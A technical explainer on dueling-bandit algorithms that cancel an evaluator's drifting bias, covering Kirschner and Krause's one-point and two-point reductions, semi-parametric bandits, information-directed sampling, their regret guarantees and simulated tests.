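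A finer grid makes matters worse because it adds options and places some of them right next to the best one. The smallest margin then shrinks towards zero, and bounds that contain 1/Δ grow without limit. The algorithms would use most of their duels to separate recipes that nobody can tell apart. They also learn nothing about a cake with 310 grams of sugar when a taster rejects one with 300 grams.

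The remedy is to let options share information. Wu and colleagues describe each pair of options by d known features, such as a film's genre or a product's category, and assume that the win probability depends on a weighted sum of these features through a known link function. The learner then estimates d weights instead of a whole matrix of win probabilities. Regret against the Borda winner is of order d^(2/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and the number of options no longer appears in it.

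Doubler can also search an infinite set if the bandit algorithm inside it can. In both cases, generalising depends on an assumption about how options resemble each other. A weighted sum of features is a restrictive assumption because it cannot represent a cake that gets better with more sugar up to a point and then worse, unless someone includes a feature with that shape. A kernel instead needs only a measure of similarity between recipes.

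## How can comparisons cancel an evaluator's bias?

In the duels described so far, an evaluator compares two options and one of them wins. Many evaluators, such as gas detectors and wine judges who award points, instead score each option separately. Scores would suit an ordinary bandit algorithm if an option always got the same score apart from random noise, but instruments drift, and judges grow stricter or milder during the day. The learner can then mistake a change in the evaluator for a difference between two options.

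Kirschner and Krause remove such changes by pairing options and randomising how the evaluator scores them. The learner uses the scores to estimate the difference between the two options, so the evaluator never has to compare them. A dueling-bandit algorithm can then treat that estimate as the outcome of a quantitative duel.

### A bias that is the same for every option

In round t the learner picks an option x_t and receives the score

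y_t = f(x_t) + b_t + ε_t.

Here f(x_t) is the option's utility and ε_t is random noise with mean zero. Large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance σ². The bias, b_t, can change from round to round, and the learner never observes it. The only assumption about b_t is that it does not depend on the option scored in that round, so any other option would have received the same bonus or penalty.

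A constant bias does no harm, and a bias that varies independently of the learner's choices only adds noise. Bias misleads the learner when it is correlated with the choice of option. Suppose two options have f(A) = 3 and f(B) = 2, the bias is 10 in the first round and 4 in the second, and there is no noise. A learner that tries B and then A sees scores of 12 and 7, and concludes that B is better by 5.

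Most bandit algorithms, including GP-UCB, are deterministic, so anyone who knows the past scores can work out which option comes next. Kim and Paik (2019), in *Contextual Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm for Semiparametric Reward Model*, describe an adversary who predicts the next option and sets the bias to minus its utility. Every score is then zero plus noise, so the learner gets no information about the utilities, however long it runs.

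Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits*, proved that an adversary can make any deterministic algorithm suffer a regret of at least T/2 over T rounds, even with two options. To see why, suppose that either A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, or the reverse. The adversary produces the same scores in both cases, so the algorithm makes the same choices. Every choice is wrong in one of the two cases, so the two regrets add up to T and the larger is at least T/2.

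The learner therefore has to randomise, and the adversary has to commit to a bias before seeing the result. Kirschner and Krause state two versions of this condition:

- **Bounded bias.** The size of b_t never exceeds C_max. The adversary fixes b_t at the start of round t and may use every option and score up to round t − 1.
- **Bounded drift.** Consecutive biases differ by at most D_max. The adversary fixes b_t at the start of round t − 1, so it may use options and scores only up to round t − 2.

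Under bounded drift, the bias can grow without limit as long as each change is small, but the adversary has to commit to the bias one round earlier.

Neither version limits the total amount of bias. An adversary can add 10 to every score indefinitely, and regret still grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the bias cannot depend on the option. In the earlier work on attacks that Kirschner and Krause review, the adversary's alterations can depend on the option, and regret grows with the total amount of corruption.

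### Two scores in random order

The two-point reduction uses two scores for each duel. The learner picks x₁ and x₂, tosses a fair coin to decide which one the evaluator scores first, and subtracts the score of x₂ from the score of x₁.

Suppose the first score has bias u and the second has bias v. Without noise, the score of x₁ minus the score of x₂ is f(x₁) − f(x₂) + (u − v) if x₁ goes first, and f(x₁) − f(x₂) − (u − v) if x₂ goes first. Each order has probability one half, so the bias terms cancel on average.

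Suppose A's true score is 3 and B's is 2, and the evaluator's bias adds 10 to the first score given and 4 to the second. Scoring A first gives A 13 and B 6, so A − B is +7. Scoring B first gives B 12 and A 7, so A − B is −5. The mean of +7 and −5 is 1, which is the true difference.

The coin toss is essential because a learner that always scored A first would get +7 every time these two biases occurred. If the judge grew stricter within every pair, repeating the comparison would only make the learner more confident in the wrong number. Randomising the order turns this systematic error into noise, which averages out over repeated comparisons.

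Both biases must also be fixed before the learner scores either option. Suppose a judge who has tasted the better option, A, scores the next one more harshly, so that the second bias is 4 after A but 8 after B. The difference between A's score and B's is then 13 − 6 = +7 when A comes first and 11 − 12 = −1 when B comes first. The mean difference is 3 instead of 1, even when the order is random.

The bound on drift matters only within a pair. The bias can change by any amount from one pair to the next, so a panel can use a different judge for each pair, however much the judges' standards differ. If two judges each score one half of a pair, the difference in their standards adds to the noise in that comparison.

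### One score and a coin toss

A single score is enough, which Kirschner and Krause themselves call surprising. In the one-point reduction the learner again picks x₁ and x₂, but uses the coin to decide which of them to have scored at all. If the coin picks x₁, the estimate of the difference is plus twice the score. If it picks x₂, the estimate is minus twice the score. The average over the two outcomes is

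½ · 2(f(x₁) + b) − ½ · 2(f(x₂) + b) = f(x₁) − f(x₂).

Under a bias of 10, A would score 13 and B would score 12. The estimate is therefore either +26 or −24, and the mean is again 1.

No single estimate of this kind resembles the true difference, but the bias cancels on average because the coin toss gives it a plus sign half the time and a minus sign the other half. This only requires the adversary to choose the bias before the coin toss. The choice can depend on everything that happened earlier, including the previous score.

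Both reductions produce a number, and the learner must use its size as well as its sign. In the example, half of the two-point estimates are positive and half are negative, while the sign of a one-point estimate depends only on the coin flip. An algorithm that counts wins, such as RUCB, would rate A and B as tied if it treated every positive estimate as a win for A.

If the estimates have a known limit D, the learner can get around this by turning an estimate d into a win for x₁ with probability (1 + d/D)/2. This produces the linear link that Doubler and MultiSBM assume. A wins 57.1% of duels with the two-point estimates, where D = 7, and 51.9% with the one-point estimates, where D = 26. Declaring a winner by the rule given earlier, with an error probability of 0.05, then takes about 590 two-point duels (1,170 scores) or 8,100 one-point duels. Converting estimates to wins adds noise, so an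 algorithm that accepts numbers directly is the better choice.

### How much noise each method adds

The error of a two-point estimate is the difference between the two biases, with either sign, plus the noise in the two scores. Kirschner and Krause bound its variance constant by D_max² + 2σ². In the example, the error is always +6 or −6, regardless of the utilities.

The error of a one-point estimate is

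±(f(x₁) + f(x₂) + 2b + 2ε).

Kirschner and Krause give the constant as 4(C_max² + σ²). With C_max = 10 and no noise, this equals 400, which corresponds to an error of 20. But the estimates of +26 and −24 are both off from the true difference by 25. The constant is correct only if C_max bounds the sum of the bias and the average utility of the two options, not just the bias. In this example, that sum is 12.5.

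This error is easy to fix by replacing C_max with C_max + B, since the paper's assumptions on f and the kernel imply that no utility exceeds B in absolute value. Regret still grows at the same rate with the number of rounds. But a learner that uses C_max alone may compute confidence intervals that are too narrow.

A fair comparison gives each method the same number of scores, so it sets one two-point duel against the average of two one-point duels under the same biases. A round's level is its bias plus the average utility of the pair. In the example, the levels are 12.5 and 6.5. The variance of the two-point duel is the squared difference of the levels, 6² = 36. The variance of the average of the one-point duels is the sum of the squared levels, 12.5² + 6.5² = 198.5. Random noise with variance σ² in each score adds 2σ² to both variances.

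The two-point method is therefore less noisy whenever the two levels have the same sign, as they do on any scale where all scores are positive. If the levels alternate between positive and negative, the one-point method is less noisy, though its variance is never less than half that of the two-point method.

Drift makes the gap much wider. Suppose the bias falls by 0.1 with every score. After a thousand scores the bias is −100, and a one-point duel between A and B has an error of 195, while a two-point duel still has an error of only 0.1. Kirschner and Krause's regret bound scales with C_max + σ for the one-point method and with D_max + σ for the two-point method, so only the two-point bound covers unbounded drift. The learner has to know C_max or D_max in advance, depending on the method.

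The one-point method is the right choice when the evaluator reacts to what it has just scored, like an instrument that readjusts after each reading. It is also the only option when a second score cannot be obtained under similar conditions. For example, a phone app cannot both send and withhold a user's noon reminder to compare the results.

### The earlier route through centred features

The idea entered the bandit literature through phone apps. In *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017) worked with HeartSteps, an Android app that encourages people to walk by sending up to five suggestions a day. How much someone walks without a suggestion depends on their schedule, the weather and much else, and no simple formula captures how it changes. The extra walking that a suggestion causes may be far more regular. The app only needs to learn this extra amount,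 because the baseline is the same whether or not it sends a suggestion.

Their algorithm sends the suggestion with a known probability π, then multiplies the observed outcome by 1 − π if it sent the suggestion and by −π if it did not. The baseline cancels on average, so the mean of this product is π(1 − π) times the effect of the suggestion. For a fair coin, the multipliers are +½ and −½, and the mean is a quarter of the effect. Multiplying the product by four gives plus or minus twice the outcome, which is the one-point reduction.

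The general formula also covers unfair coins. If the learner scores A with probability 0.2 under a bias of 10, its estimate is 13/0.2 = 65 when it picks A and −12/0.8 = −15 when it picks B. The mean is still 1, but the standard deviation rises from 25 to 32. A learner that shows the better option most of the time gets noisier estimates.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the approach to many options. They describe each option by a list of d known features, also written x, and assume that its utility is a weighted sum of these features, x·θ, with unknown weights θ. The score is this sum plus an arbitrary bias and noise. Such models are called semi-parametric because they use a few parameters to describe the utility but assume no formula for the bias.

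Ordinary regression of scores on features fails here, since it attributes part of the bias to the features. The remedy is to centre them. In each round the learner draws its option from a probability distribution of its own choosing, so it knows the average feature vector x̄ under that distribution. It then regresses the scores on x − x̄:

θ̂ = (Σ(x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ(x − x̄)y,

where λ is a small constant that stabilises the calculation. Kim (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits*, gives a short proof that the bias drops out. Split the score into (x − x̄)·θ, a middle part x̄·θ + b, and noise. The middle part is already settled when the learner draws its option. The factor x − x̄ averages zero over the draw, so its product with the middle part also averages zero.

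The formula also shows why a deterministic learner fails. If it picks one option with certainty, x equals x̄, so every centred feature is zero and the estimate never changes.

When the learner chooses between just two options with a fair coin, the average x̄ lies halfway between x₁ and x₂, so x − x̄ is plus or minus half of x₁ − x₂. Multiplying this by the score gives a quarter of (x₁ − x₂) times the one-point estimate d = ±2y. The squared term in the formula becomes a quarter of (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂)ᵀ. Cancelling the quarters changes λ to 4λ and leaves an ordinary least-squares fit of the one-point estimates to feature differences. Kirschner and Krause point out this equivalence. Their reduction is thus a shorter derivation of a known estimator, and it extends to utilities that are not weighted sums of features.

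### Doubly-robust estimation

The centred estimator is doubly robust. In the original setting for such estimators, a statistician analyses data that somebody else collected and has to estimate both the baseline and the probability that each case received its treatment. The answer is right if either estimate is accurate. A bandit learner makes its own draws, so it has the exact probabilities. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could therefore use zero, the crudest possible guess, as the baseline.

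A better guess makes the estimates less noisy. Huch, Golbus and colleagues (2023) observe in *RoME*, a later algorithm for health apps, that multiplying raw outcomes makes estimates highly variable and learning slow. They first predict both outcomes from other data, then estimate the difference by adding a correction to the predicted difference. For a fair coin, the correction is plus or minus twice the gap between the observed score and its prediction.

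Suppose the predicted scores are 12 for A and 11.5 for B, while the actual scores, including a bias of 10, would be 13 and 12. The predicted difference is 0.5. If the coin picks A, the estimate is 0.5 + 2(13 − 12) = 2.5, and if it picks B, the estimate is 0.5 − 2(12 − 11.5) = −0.5. The mean is still 1, the true difference, even though both predictions were wrong, and the error of each estimate has fallen from 25 to 1.5.

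Even the previous score can serve as the prediction for both options. When the bias drifts slowly, consecutive scores stay close however far the bias has moved overall, so this variant can tolerate drift that would overwhelm the plain one-point method. It still needs only one new score per duel.

### Algorithms for semi-parametric bandits

Krishnamurthy and colleagues built their estimator into an algorithm called BOSE (Bandit Orthogonalized Semiparametric Estimation). In each round, it uses the data so far to discard options that are worse than some other option. It then looks for a distribution over the rest that varies the features enough for the learner to gain a lot of information whenever the potential regret is high. The regret grows like d√T up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best general guarantee without bias. The algorithm is slow because it has to solve an optimisation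 problem in every round to find the distribution.

Kim and Paik replaced this step with Thompson sampling of the weights θ. The sampling supplies the required randomness, and the algorithm centres the features using the probability that it would pick each option. The guarantee is weaker by a factor of √d, but the method is faster.

In their simulations with six options, ordinary Thompson sampling had a median regret of 9,026 when the bias grew with the logarithm of time, compared with 1,186 for the semi-parametric version and 3,772 for the method of Greenewald and colleagues. Without any bias, ordinary Thompson sampling had a regret of 7 and the semi-parametric version had 55. This extra regret was small compared with the regret that the semi-parametric version avoided when there was bias.

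In *Experimental Design for Semiparametric Bandits*, Kim, Kim and Oh (2025) lowered the regret to √(dT log K) for K options, up to further logarithmic factors. For a list of 100 unrelated options, where d = K, this reduces the leading factor from 100√T to about 10√T, ignoring logarithms. They also proved the first bound for this model that grows only logarithmically with T when one option is clearly best.

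Their sampling plan resembles a series of one-point duels. Half the draws go to one reference option, and the other half are spread over the remaining options to measure each one's difference from the reference about equally well. A learner could produce the same draws by choosing an opponent for the reference and then tossing a coin to decide which of the two to sample.

Kim (2026) studies how many scores it takes to identify the best option with a given confidence. In the worst case over biases, this number is at least of the same order as in a problem without bias whose features are differences from a reference option. Kim's algorithm comes close to this limit, with an extra term of order d² and logarithmic factors. In one simulated problem, it identified the best option in all 100 runs, while a leading method for unbiased scores chose the wrong option in all 100.

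### From instruments to human raters

Kirschner and Krause motivate their model with three uses, none of which involves a person giving ratings. One is tuning free-electron lasers, where a gas detector measures the signal and operators have to readjust the detector's amplification as the signal grows. These adjustments can shift the reading at any time, even when the laser has not changed.

Another use is with a group of learners that work in parallel, each tuning one setting of a machine whose total performance is a sum of separate contributions. Each learner receives only the total, so the others' contributions act as a bias in its feedback. If the learners do not communicate, this bias does not depend on what the learner picks in that round. The last use is defence against attackers who tamper with the feedback but cannot tailor the tampering to the current option.

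Applying the model to people is a natural extension. It fits a rater whose general severity changes over a session while their view of the options stays the same. The rater must give scores rather than choices, and their severity must not depend on which option they are scoring. Subtracting scores does not remove a bias that depends on the option, such as a preference for longer answers or familiar brands.

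Work on semi-parametric bandits partly addresses this problem. Kim and Paik treat the bias as a website visitor's general tendency to click on whatever article the front page shows. They replayed nine days of logs from Yahoo's news page, where the site had chosen among 20 articles at random. Over 1.9 million visits, their method collected about 90,700 clicks on average, compared with 86,900 for ordinary Thompson sampling and 66,700 for random choice. Allowing for the bias thus increased clicks by 4.4% over ordinary Thompson sampling. The evaluation assumed that visitors arrive independently, so it did not test a bias that responds to earlier choices.

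Kim's paper comes closest to the case of a human rater. It uses Jester, a collection of joke ratings in which some people rate nearly every joke high and others rate nearly every joke low. Kim took eight jokes and the 50,699 people who had rated all of them, then drew a person at random for each simulated score. With 3,000 scores, the bias-correcting method ranked the best joke first in 65% of 100 runs, compared with 58% for uniform sampling with plain averages. With 5,000 scores, the figures were 69% and 58%.

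These differences are too small to support strong conclusions with 100 runs each, and the two methods divided their scores differently among the jokes. Drawing a new person each time also makes the bias independent of the joke, so plain averages were already right in the long run. The test therefore measured how the methods handle noise and did not cover a rater whose bias drifts.

A longer experiment let each method run until it was confident of its answer. Kim's algorithm found the best joke in 97% of runs, using about 61,500 ratings on average. Of the standard methods Kim reports, the one that needed the fewest ratings used 105,900 and found the best joke in 98% of runs. Its noise setting was picked afterwards from seven candidates. Kim's algorithm needed far fewer ratings, but 61,500 is still a lot for choosing among eight jokes. Each rating came from a separate draw, so the algorithm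 never had the same person score two jokes in a row and subtracted one score from the other. The two-point method would do this, which would cancel any general tendency of the rater to score high or low.

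## How does Kirschner and Krause's algorithm choose what to compare, and how well does it work?

The two reductions turn biased scores into noisy differences between two options, and Kirschner and Krause propose an algorithm that chooses which two to compare. It accepts quantitative duels from any source, and because it uses a kernel, it can search large or continuous design spaces. They present it as the first efficient kernel-based algorithm for dueling bandits with a guarantee on total regret.

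In each round, the algorithm picks a favourite (the option with the highest estimated utility) and a challenger. It then tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to compare the two or show the favourite twice. Comparing the two provides information, while showing the favourite twice keeps regret low.

### Estimating utilities from differences

The algorithm begins each round by fitting a function to all past duels. If duel i compared options aᵢ and bᵢ and produced the number dᵢ, the fitted function is the f that minimises

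Σ (f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ) − dᵢ)² + λ‖f‖².

The first term measures how badly f fits the observed differences. The second penalises large or rough functions, with a weight λ. The solution μ(x) has the same form as the Gaussian-process formulas given earlier, except that each observation is now a duel. The similarity between an option x and duel i is k(x, aᵢ) − k(x, bᵢ), and the similarity between duels i and j is

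k(aᵢ, aⱼ) − k(aᵢ, bⱼ) − k(bᵢ, aⱼ) + k(bᵢ, bⱼ).

This last expression is the dueling kernel. Its sign flips if the two options in one of the duels trade places.

Suppose the options are cakes with different amounts of sugar, the kernel is squared-exponential with l = 20 grams, and λ = 1. In the only duel so far, the cake with 300 grams beat the cake with 360 grams by 1.5 points. The estimated utilities are +0.50 at 300 grams and −0.50 at 360 grams. Their difference is 1.0 instead of 1.5 because the penalty pulls the function towards zero. The duel also changes the estimates for cakes that nobody has tasted. For example, the estimate for a cake with 320 grams is +0.24.

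The algorithm also needs to know how uncertain each difference is. Let k_t(x, z) be the covariance between f(x) and f(z) that remains after the duels so far. The variance of the difference is

ψ(x, z) = k_t(x, x) + k_t(z, z) − 2k_t(x, z).

In the example, the duel lowers ψ from 1.98 to 0.66 for the two cakes it compares, and from 0.79 to 0.70 for the cakes with 300 and 320 grams.

GP-UCB uses the uncertainty of single options, which would be misleading here. After 100 duels between the same two cakes, ψ is only 0.01, but the variance of each cake's own utility is still 0.51. More duels would barely reduce that variance, because a duel gives no information about the level that the two utilities share.

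The formula for ψ in the 2021 paper squares the first two terms, which must be a mistake. With the squares, ψ would be −0.49 after those 100 duels, and a variance cannot be negative. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) gives the formula without the squares.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated difference stays within √(β·ψ(x, z)) of the true one in all rounds, where

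√β = ρ·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)) + √λ·B.

K is the matrix of similarities between past duels, B is the bound on the norm of f, and ρ² is the variance constant of a duel. The evaluator's bias affects the algorithm only through ρ, but the effect can be large. In the earlier example, with utilities of 3 and 2 and biases of 10 and 4, ρ is 20 for one-point duels and 6 for two-point duels. Suppose the learner duels only these two options, the kernel treats them as unrelated, and δ = 0.05. Even if we leave out B, it takes about 6,200 one-point duels or 460 two-point duels for the margin of error to shrink to 1, the true difference in utility.

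### How wrong could the favourite be?

The favourite x̂ has the highest estimate, but another option may really be better. The largest plausible regret from showing the favourite is

δ_t = max over z of [μ(z) − μ(x̂) + √(β·ψ(x̂, z))].

(The symbol δ without a subscript is still the error probability.) No rival has a higher estimate than the favourite, so μ(z) − μ(x̂) is never positive. A rival can raise δ_t only if its margin of error is larger than its estimated deficit.

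For every option x, the algorithm then computes a gap estimate,

g(x) = δ_t + μ(x̂) − μ(x),

which adds the option's estimated deficit to the favourite's own plausible regret. The favourite's gap estimate is therefore δ_t.

The gap estimate g(x) leaves out the uncertainty in the difference between x and the favourite, so the true shortfall of x can exceed g(x). But it is at most 2g(x) as long as the confidence bounds hold. Because x is one of the rivals in the definition of δ_t, δ_t is at least μ(x) − μ(x̂) + √(β·ψ(x̂, x)). Adding the deficit μ(x̂) − μ(x) to both sides shows that g(x) is at least √(β·ψ(x̂, x)), which is the margin of error it leaves out.

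### Regret per unit of information

To weigh low regret against information, the algorithm uses information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014). Their method chooses a probability distribution over actions that minimises the information ratio,

(expected regret)² / (expected information gain).

Russo and Van Roy describe this ratio as the squared regret per bit of information. In one of their examples, only one of K options gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. An extra option gives a small reward whose size reveals which of the K is best. Upper-confidence-bound methods and Thompson sampling never try this extra option because it cannot be the best, so they rule out the K options one at a time. Information-directed sampling finds the best option by trying the extra one once.

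Duels have the same structure, because only duels between different options are informative, and none of these is better than showing the best option twice. If GP-UCB treated every pair as an action, it would show the option with the highest upper bound twice, learn nothing and repeat that choice forever.

This is also why the method needs to randomise its choices. Russo and Van Roy consider a learner with one option of known value and another of unknown value. If a deterministic rule ever picks the known option, it gains no new information and so picks it again in every later round. A deterministic rule that never picks the known option keeps picking the unknown one even when it is bad. Randomising avoids both problems, and minimising the ratio never requires mixing more than two actions.

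Kirschner and Krause fix one of the two actions in advance. It is always the favourite shown twice, and the other is a duel between the favourite and a challenger z, with probability p. The algorithm picks the z and p that minimise

[(1 − p)·δ_t + p·g(z)]² / [p·ln(1 + ψ(x̂, z))].

The logarithm measures the information the duel would provide about f. For a given challenger, the best probability is p = δ_t/(g(z) − δ_t), or 1 if this fraction exceeds 1. With this p, the expected gap (1 − p)·δ_t + p·g(z) is at most 2δ_t. The algorithm therefore explores freely until the favourite is well established, and rarely after that.

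### One round in numbers

Suppose √β = 0.85 and there are two possible challengers. Candidate 1 is an estimated 0.4 behind the favourite, with ψ = 0.5, and candidate 2 is an estimated 0.1 behind, with ψ = 0.1. Candidate 1 could plausibly beat the favourite by 0.85·√0.5 − 0.4 = 0.20, and candidate 2 by 0.85·√0.1 − 0.1 = 0.17. δ_t is the larger of these values, 0.20.

| | Gap estimate | ψ | Information | Best p | Ratio |
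|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 1 | 0.94 |

Candidate 1 has the lower ratio, although it looks worse than candidate 2. A duel with candidate 1 has twice the gap estimate of a duel with candidate 2 but provides more than four times as much information. The algorithm therefore duels the favourite against candidate 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise shows the favourite twice.

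With λ = 1, the duel lowers ψ for candidate 1 from 0.5 to 0.33, which reduces the margin of error to about 0.49, ignoring the slight growth of β. If the favourite wins by 1.0, its estimated lead grows from 0.4 to 0.6. This exceeds the margin of error, so candidate 1 is no longer a plausible winner. If the favourite loses by 1.0, its estimated lead falls to −0.07, which puts candidate 1 ahead.

If the coin selects the favourite twice, the estimates stay the same, so the next round starts with the same challenger and probability. In this example, the learner waits two rounds on average for a duel. If only the final choice matters, the learner can skip the rounds without a duel.

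The formula counts the regret from only one of the two options in each duel. If it counted both, the best probability for candidate 1 would be 1 instead of 0.5. The algorithm therefore explores somewhat less than it would with an exact calculation, but this provably increases the regret bound by at most a constant factor.

### The regret guarantees

Theorem 1 bounds the regret after T duels, where each duel adds the utility shortfalls of both options. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total is at most of order

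√(T·β·(γ_T + ln(1/δ))),

where γ_T is the information gain and β takes its value after T duels. Since β itself grows in proportion to γ_T, this is roughly ρ·γ_T·√T, the same rate as the guarantee for GP-UCB when f has bounded norm. A learner that sees only differences therefore pays no more, in the order of growth, than one that sees noisy utilities.

Bounds on the information gain for single options carry over to duels, because a noisy difference is computed from two noisy values and cannot contain more information than they do together. For the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, Theorem 1 then gives a bound of √T·(log T)^(d+1). The 2021 paper prints the exponent as 2d + 2, which is larger than necessary. For rough functions of many variables, the guarantee has the same weakness as the one for GP-UCB.

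The proof starts from a general bound that Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause proved in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020). By the definition of the information ratio, the expected regret of a round equals the square root of the ratio times the information gained. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of these square roots by

√(sum of the ratios × total information).

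If no ratio exceeds 12β, the total is at most √(12β·T·γ_T), apart from smaller terms.

To show that the ratio is at most 12β, we need only one duel that meets this bound, because the algorithm's choice is at least as good under its own formula. The favourite against the rival that sets δ_t, with p = 1, is such a duel. That rival's gap estimate is exactly √(β·ψ), and in the example candidate 1 has 0.6 = 0.85·√0.5. The combined gap of the two options is at most twice this estimate, so its square is at most 4βψ and the ratio is at most 4βψ/ln(1 + ψ). The kernel is at most 1, which keeps ψ below 4. In that range ψ is at most 3·ln(1 + ψ), so the ratio is at most 12β. In the worked round, 12β is 8.7 and the actual ratio, counting both options, is 1.8.

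This argument would also cover a simpler algorithm that always duels the favourite against the rival that sets δ_t. The coin matters for Theorem 2, which applies to a finite list with a unique best option. If Δmin is the shortfall of the second-best option, the regret is at most of order

β·(γ_T + ln(T/δ)) / Δmin.

As uncertainty about the favourite falls, δ_t shrinks, while the challenger's gap estimate stays above Δmin/2. Duels therefore become less likely, and the information ratio, which is at most 96·β·δ_t/Δmin, also falls. For example, with a gap estimate of 0.6 and δ_t = 0.02, the algorithm duels about once in 29 rounds.

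When the utility is a weighted sum of d features, the bound in Theorem 2 becomes d²(log T)²/Δmin. This grows faster with T, by a factor of log T, than the logarithmic growth that Kim and colleagues proved for this model four years later. Theorem 2 is of little use on a fine grid, where Δmin is close to zero and Theorem 1 gives the better bound.

Corollary 1 applies these results to biased scores. With B fixed, the one-point method's regret is of order (C_max + σ)·√T·(γ_T + ln(1/δ)). The two-point method uses two scores per duel, and its bound has D_max in place of C_max. As printed, the corollary multiplies β by the factor containing C_max or D_max, although β already includes it. Kirschner and Krause's result for weighted sums, C_max·d·√T, includes the factor only once and matches the rate for the BOSE algorithm.

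The algorithm needs B and the relevant bias bound in advance because β depends on both. If the bound is too low, the confidence intervals can miss the true values and the guarantee no longer holds. If it is too high, the algorithm wastes duels on rivals it could have ruled out. Someone tuning a laser may know how far a detector's readings can jump, but it is harder to predict how far a judge's standards might drift. Kirschner and Krause leave removing this assumption to future work, and Kim and colleagues still assume a known bound.

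### The saving in computation

The 2020 method treats each pair of options as one action, so a set X of options has |X|² actions. In each round, it compares every action with every other to estimate the gaps, and tries every combination of two actions to find the best distribution. Both computations take on the order of |X|⁴ steps, or about 656 billion for 900 options.

The 2021 algorithm needs about |X| steps once it has updated the kernel estimates. Because the best p has a simple formula, the algorithm can find the favourite in one pass over the options, δ_t in a second and the challenger in a third. The guarantees keep the same order of growth. In a continuous space, the algorithm has to maximise or minimise these expressions over all inputs, and the expressions can have many local optima, as in ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

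Computing the kernel estimates also takes time, and the total over a whole run grows with the cube of the number of duels. This is rarely a problem with human evaluators, because people take much longer to make a few hundred comparisons than a computer takes to process them.

### Six simulated tests

Kirschner and Krause tested the algorithm only in simulation, with no human evaluators. They repeated each test 50 times and counted both scores when evaluating the two-point version.

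In four of the tests, the utility was a weighted sum of features. Each run drew 20 options at random from the unit sphere in four dimensions and added noise with variance 1 to every score. Kirschner and Krause compared their algorithm with LinUCB, an upper-confidence-bound method for such utilities that ignores bias, and with BOSE and semi-parametric Thompson sampling. They replaced some cautious theoretical constants in the last two with values that worked better in practice, which made the comparison fairer.

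The other two tests used the camelback function, a standard benchmark with two equally high peaks and several lower ones, on a 30 by 30 grid with a noise variance of 0.1. BOSE and semi-parametric Thompson sampling only handle functions that are weighted sums of features, so GP-UCB was the only baseline.

| Test | Bias in round t | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 options | None | LinUCB best, both new versions and Thompson sampling close behind |
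| 20 options | Minus the previous score | Two-point version clearly best |
| 20 options | −0.1t | Only the two-point version works |
| 20 options | −0.1t plus the previous score | One-point version and Thompson sampling do well |
| Camelback | Recalibration | GP-UCB level with the two-point version, one-point version behind |
| Camelback | sin(0.2t) − 0.1t | Only the two-point version works |

LinUCB had the lowest regret when there was no bias, since correcting for bias brought no benefit. All three kinds of bias greatly increased LinUCB's regret. BOSE's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds when the bias was bounded, but the method was inefficient.

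The clearest result came from steady drift, where the one-point version's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds while the two-point version kept working. The one-point version's guarantee does not cover unbounded drift. The outcome was the same in the camelback test where the bias both drifted and oscillated.

The second test is harder to interpret because its bias breaks an assumption of the two-point method. The method requires both biases in a pair to be fixed before either option is scored, but in this test the second bias is minus the first score. Suppose A has utility 3 and B has utility 2, with no noise and no bias on the first score. If A goes first, A scores 3 and B scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the difference (A minus B) is 4. If B goes first, B scores 2 and A scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the difference is −1. The mean is 1.5, although the true difference is 1. On average, this bias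 therefore exaggerates differences without changing their direction, which may explain part of the two-point version's success.

In the fourth test, the second score of a pair has the first score added to it. The same calculation, without the drift, gives differences of −2 and +3, with a mean of 0.5. The bias now hides half of the true difference, which fits the two-point version's weaker results. Kirschner and Krause describe this bias as bounded, but their printed formula does not bound it, so their code may have used a different one. Neither test shows how the two-point method performs under a bias that meets its conditions.

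The recalibration test most resembles the laser application. A simulated instrument shifted its output back into the range from −0.1 to 0.1 whenever the average of the last ten readings left that range. GP-UCB, which made no correction for this, did as well as the two-point version. Kirschner and Krause conclude that upper-confidence-bound methods tolerate some corruption. Someone with such an instrument might therefore gain nothing from the more complicated method, at least on a function like this one.

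The camelback tests also used a β of 1, which Kirschner and Krause chose because it worked better in practice. The theory requires a much larger value. The function falls to −2.5 at some corners of the grid, so B is at least 2.5, and under the drifting bias the formula gives a β of at least 14 for the two-point version. The algorithm that produced the good results therefore used narrower confidence intervals than the guarantee allows. Theorem 2 would not apply to these tests in any case, because the function has the same value when both coordinates change sign, so a symmetric grid has no unique best point.

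### Later extensions

Kirschner and colleagues (2023) place the algorithm in a broader theory of partial monitoring. One of their results supports mixing the favourite with a single alternative. If the alternative can be any action, the best such mixture has an information ratio at most 4/3 times the minimum over all distributions. This bound does not apply directly to the 2021 algorithm, which restricts the alternative to duels that include the favourite. That restriction makes the 2021 algorithm fast, while the general method needs about |X|² steps for duels. For the faster version, they refer readers to the 2021 algorithm.

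The same paper addresses a weakness in how the algorithm measures information. The term ln(1 + ψ) rewards learning about f in general, while Russo and Van Roy's original version counts only information about which option is best. In their example, a shop can display any number of products to a customer. Displaying everything is always best, but a learner rewarded for learning all the customer's preferences may hide their favourite product to find out which they like second best. Kirschner and colleagues propose an alternative measure for weighted sums of features. It finds the two plausible sets of weights that differ most in how they compare options, and rewards duels that would tell them apart. The regret guarantees still hold, up to constant factors, but the measure takes more computation.

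They also study duels in which the learner can compare only certain pairs. If A and C cannot be compared directly, the learner has to estimate their difference through intermediate options, such as by duelling A against B and B against C. Some of these intermediate options may be poor, and showing them adds regret. The regret guarantee weakens from √T to T^(2/3), and weakens further as the chains of comparisons get longer.

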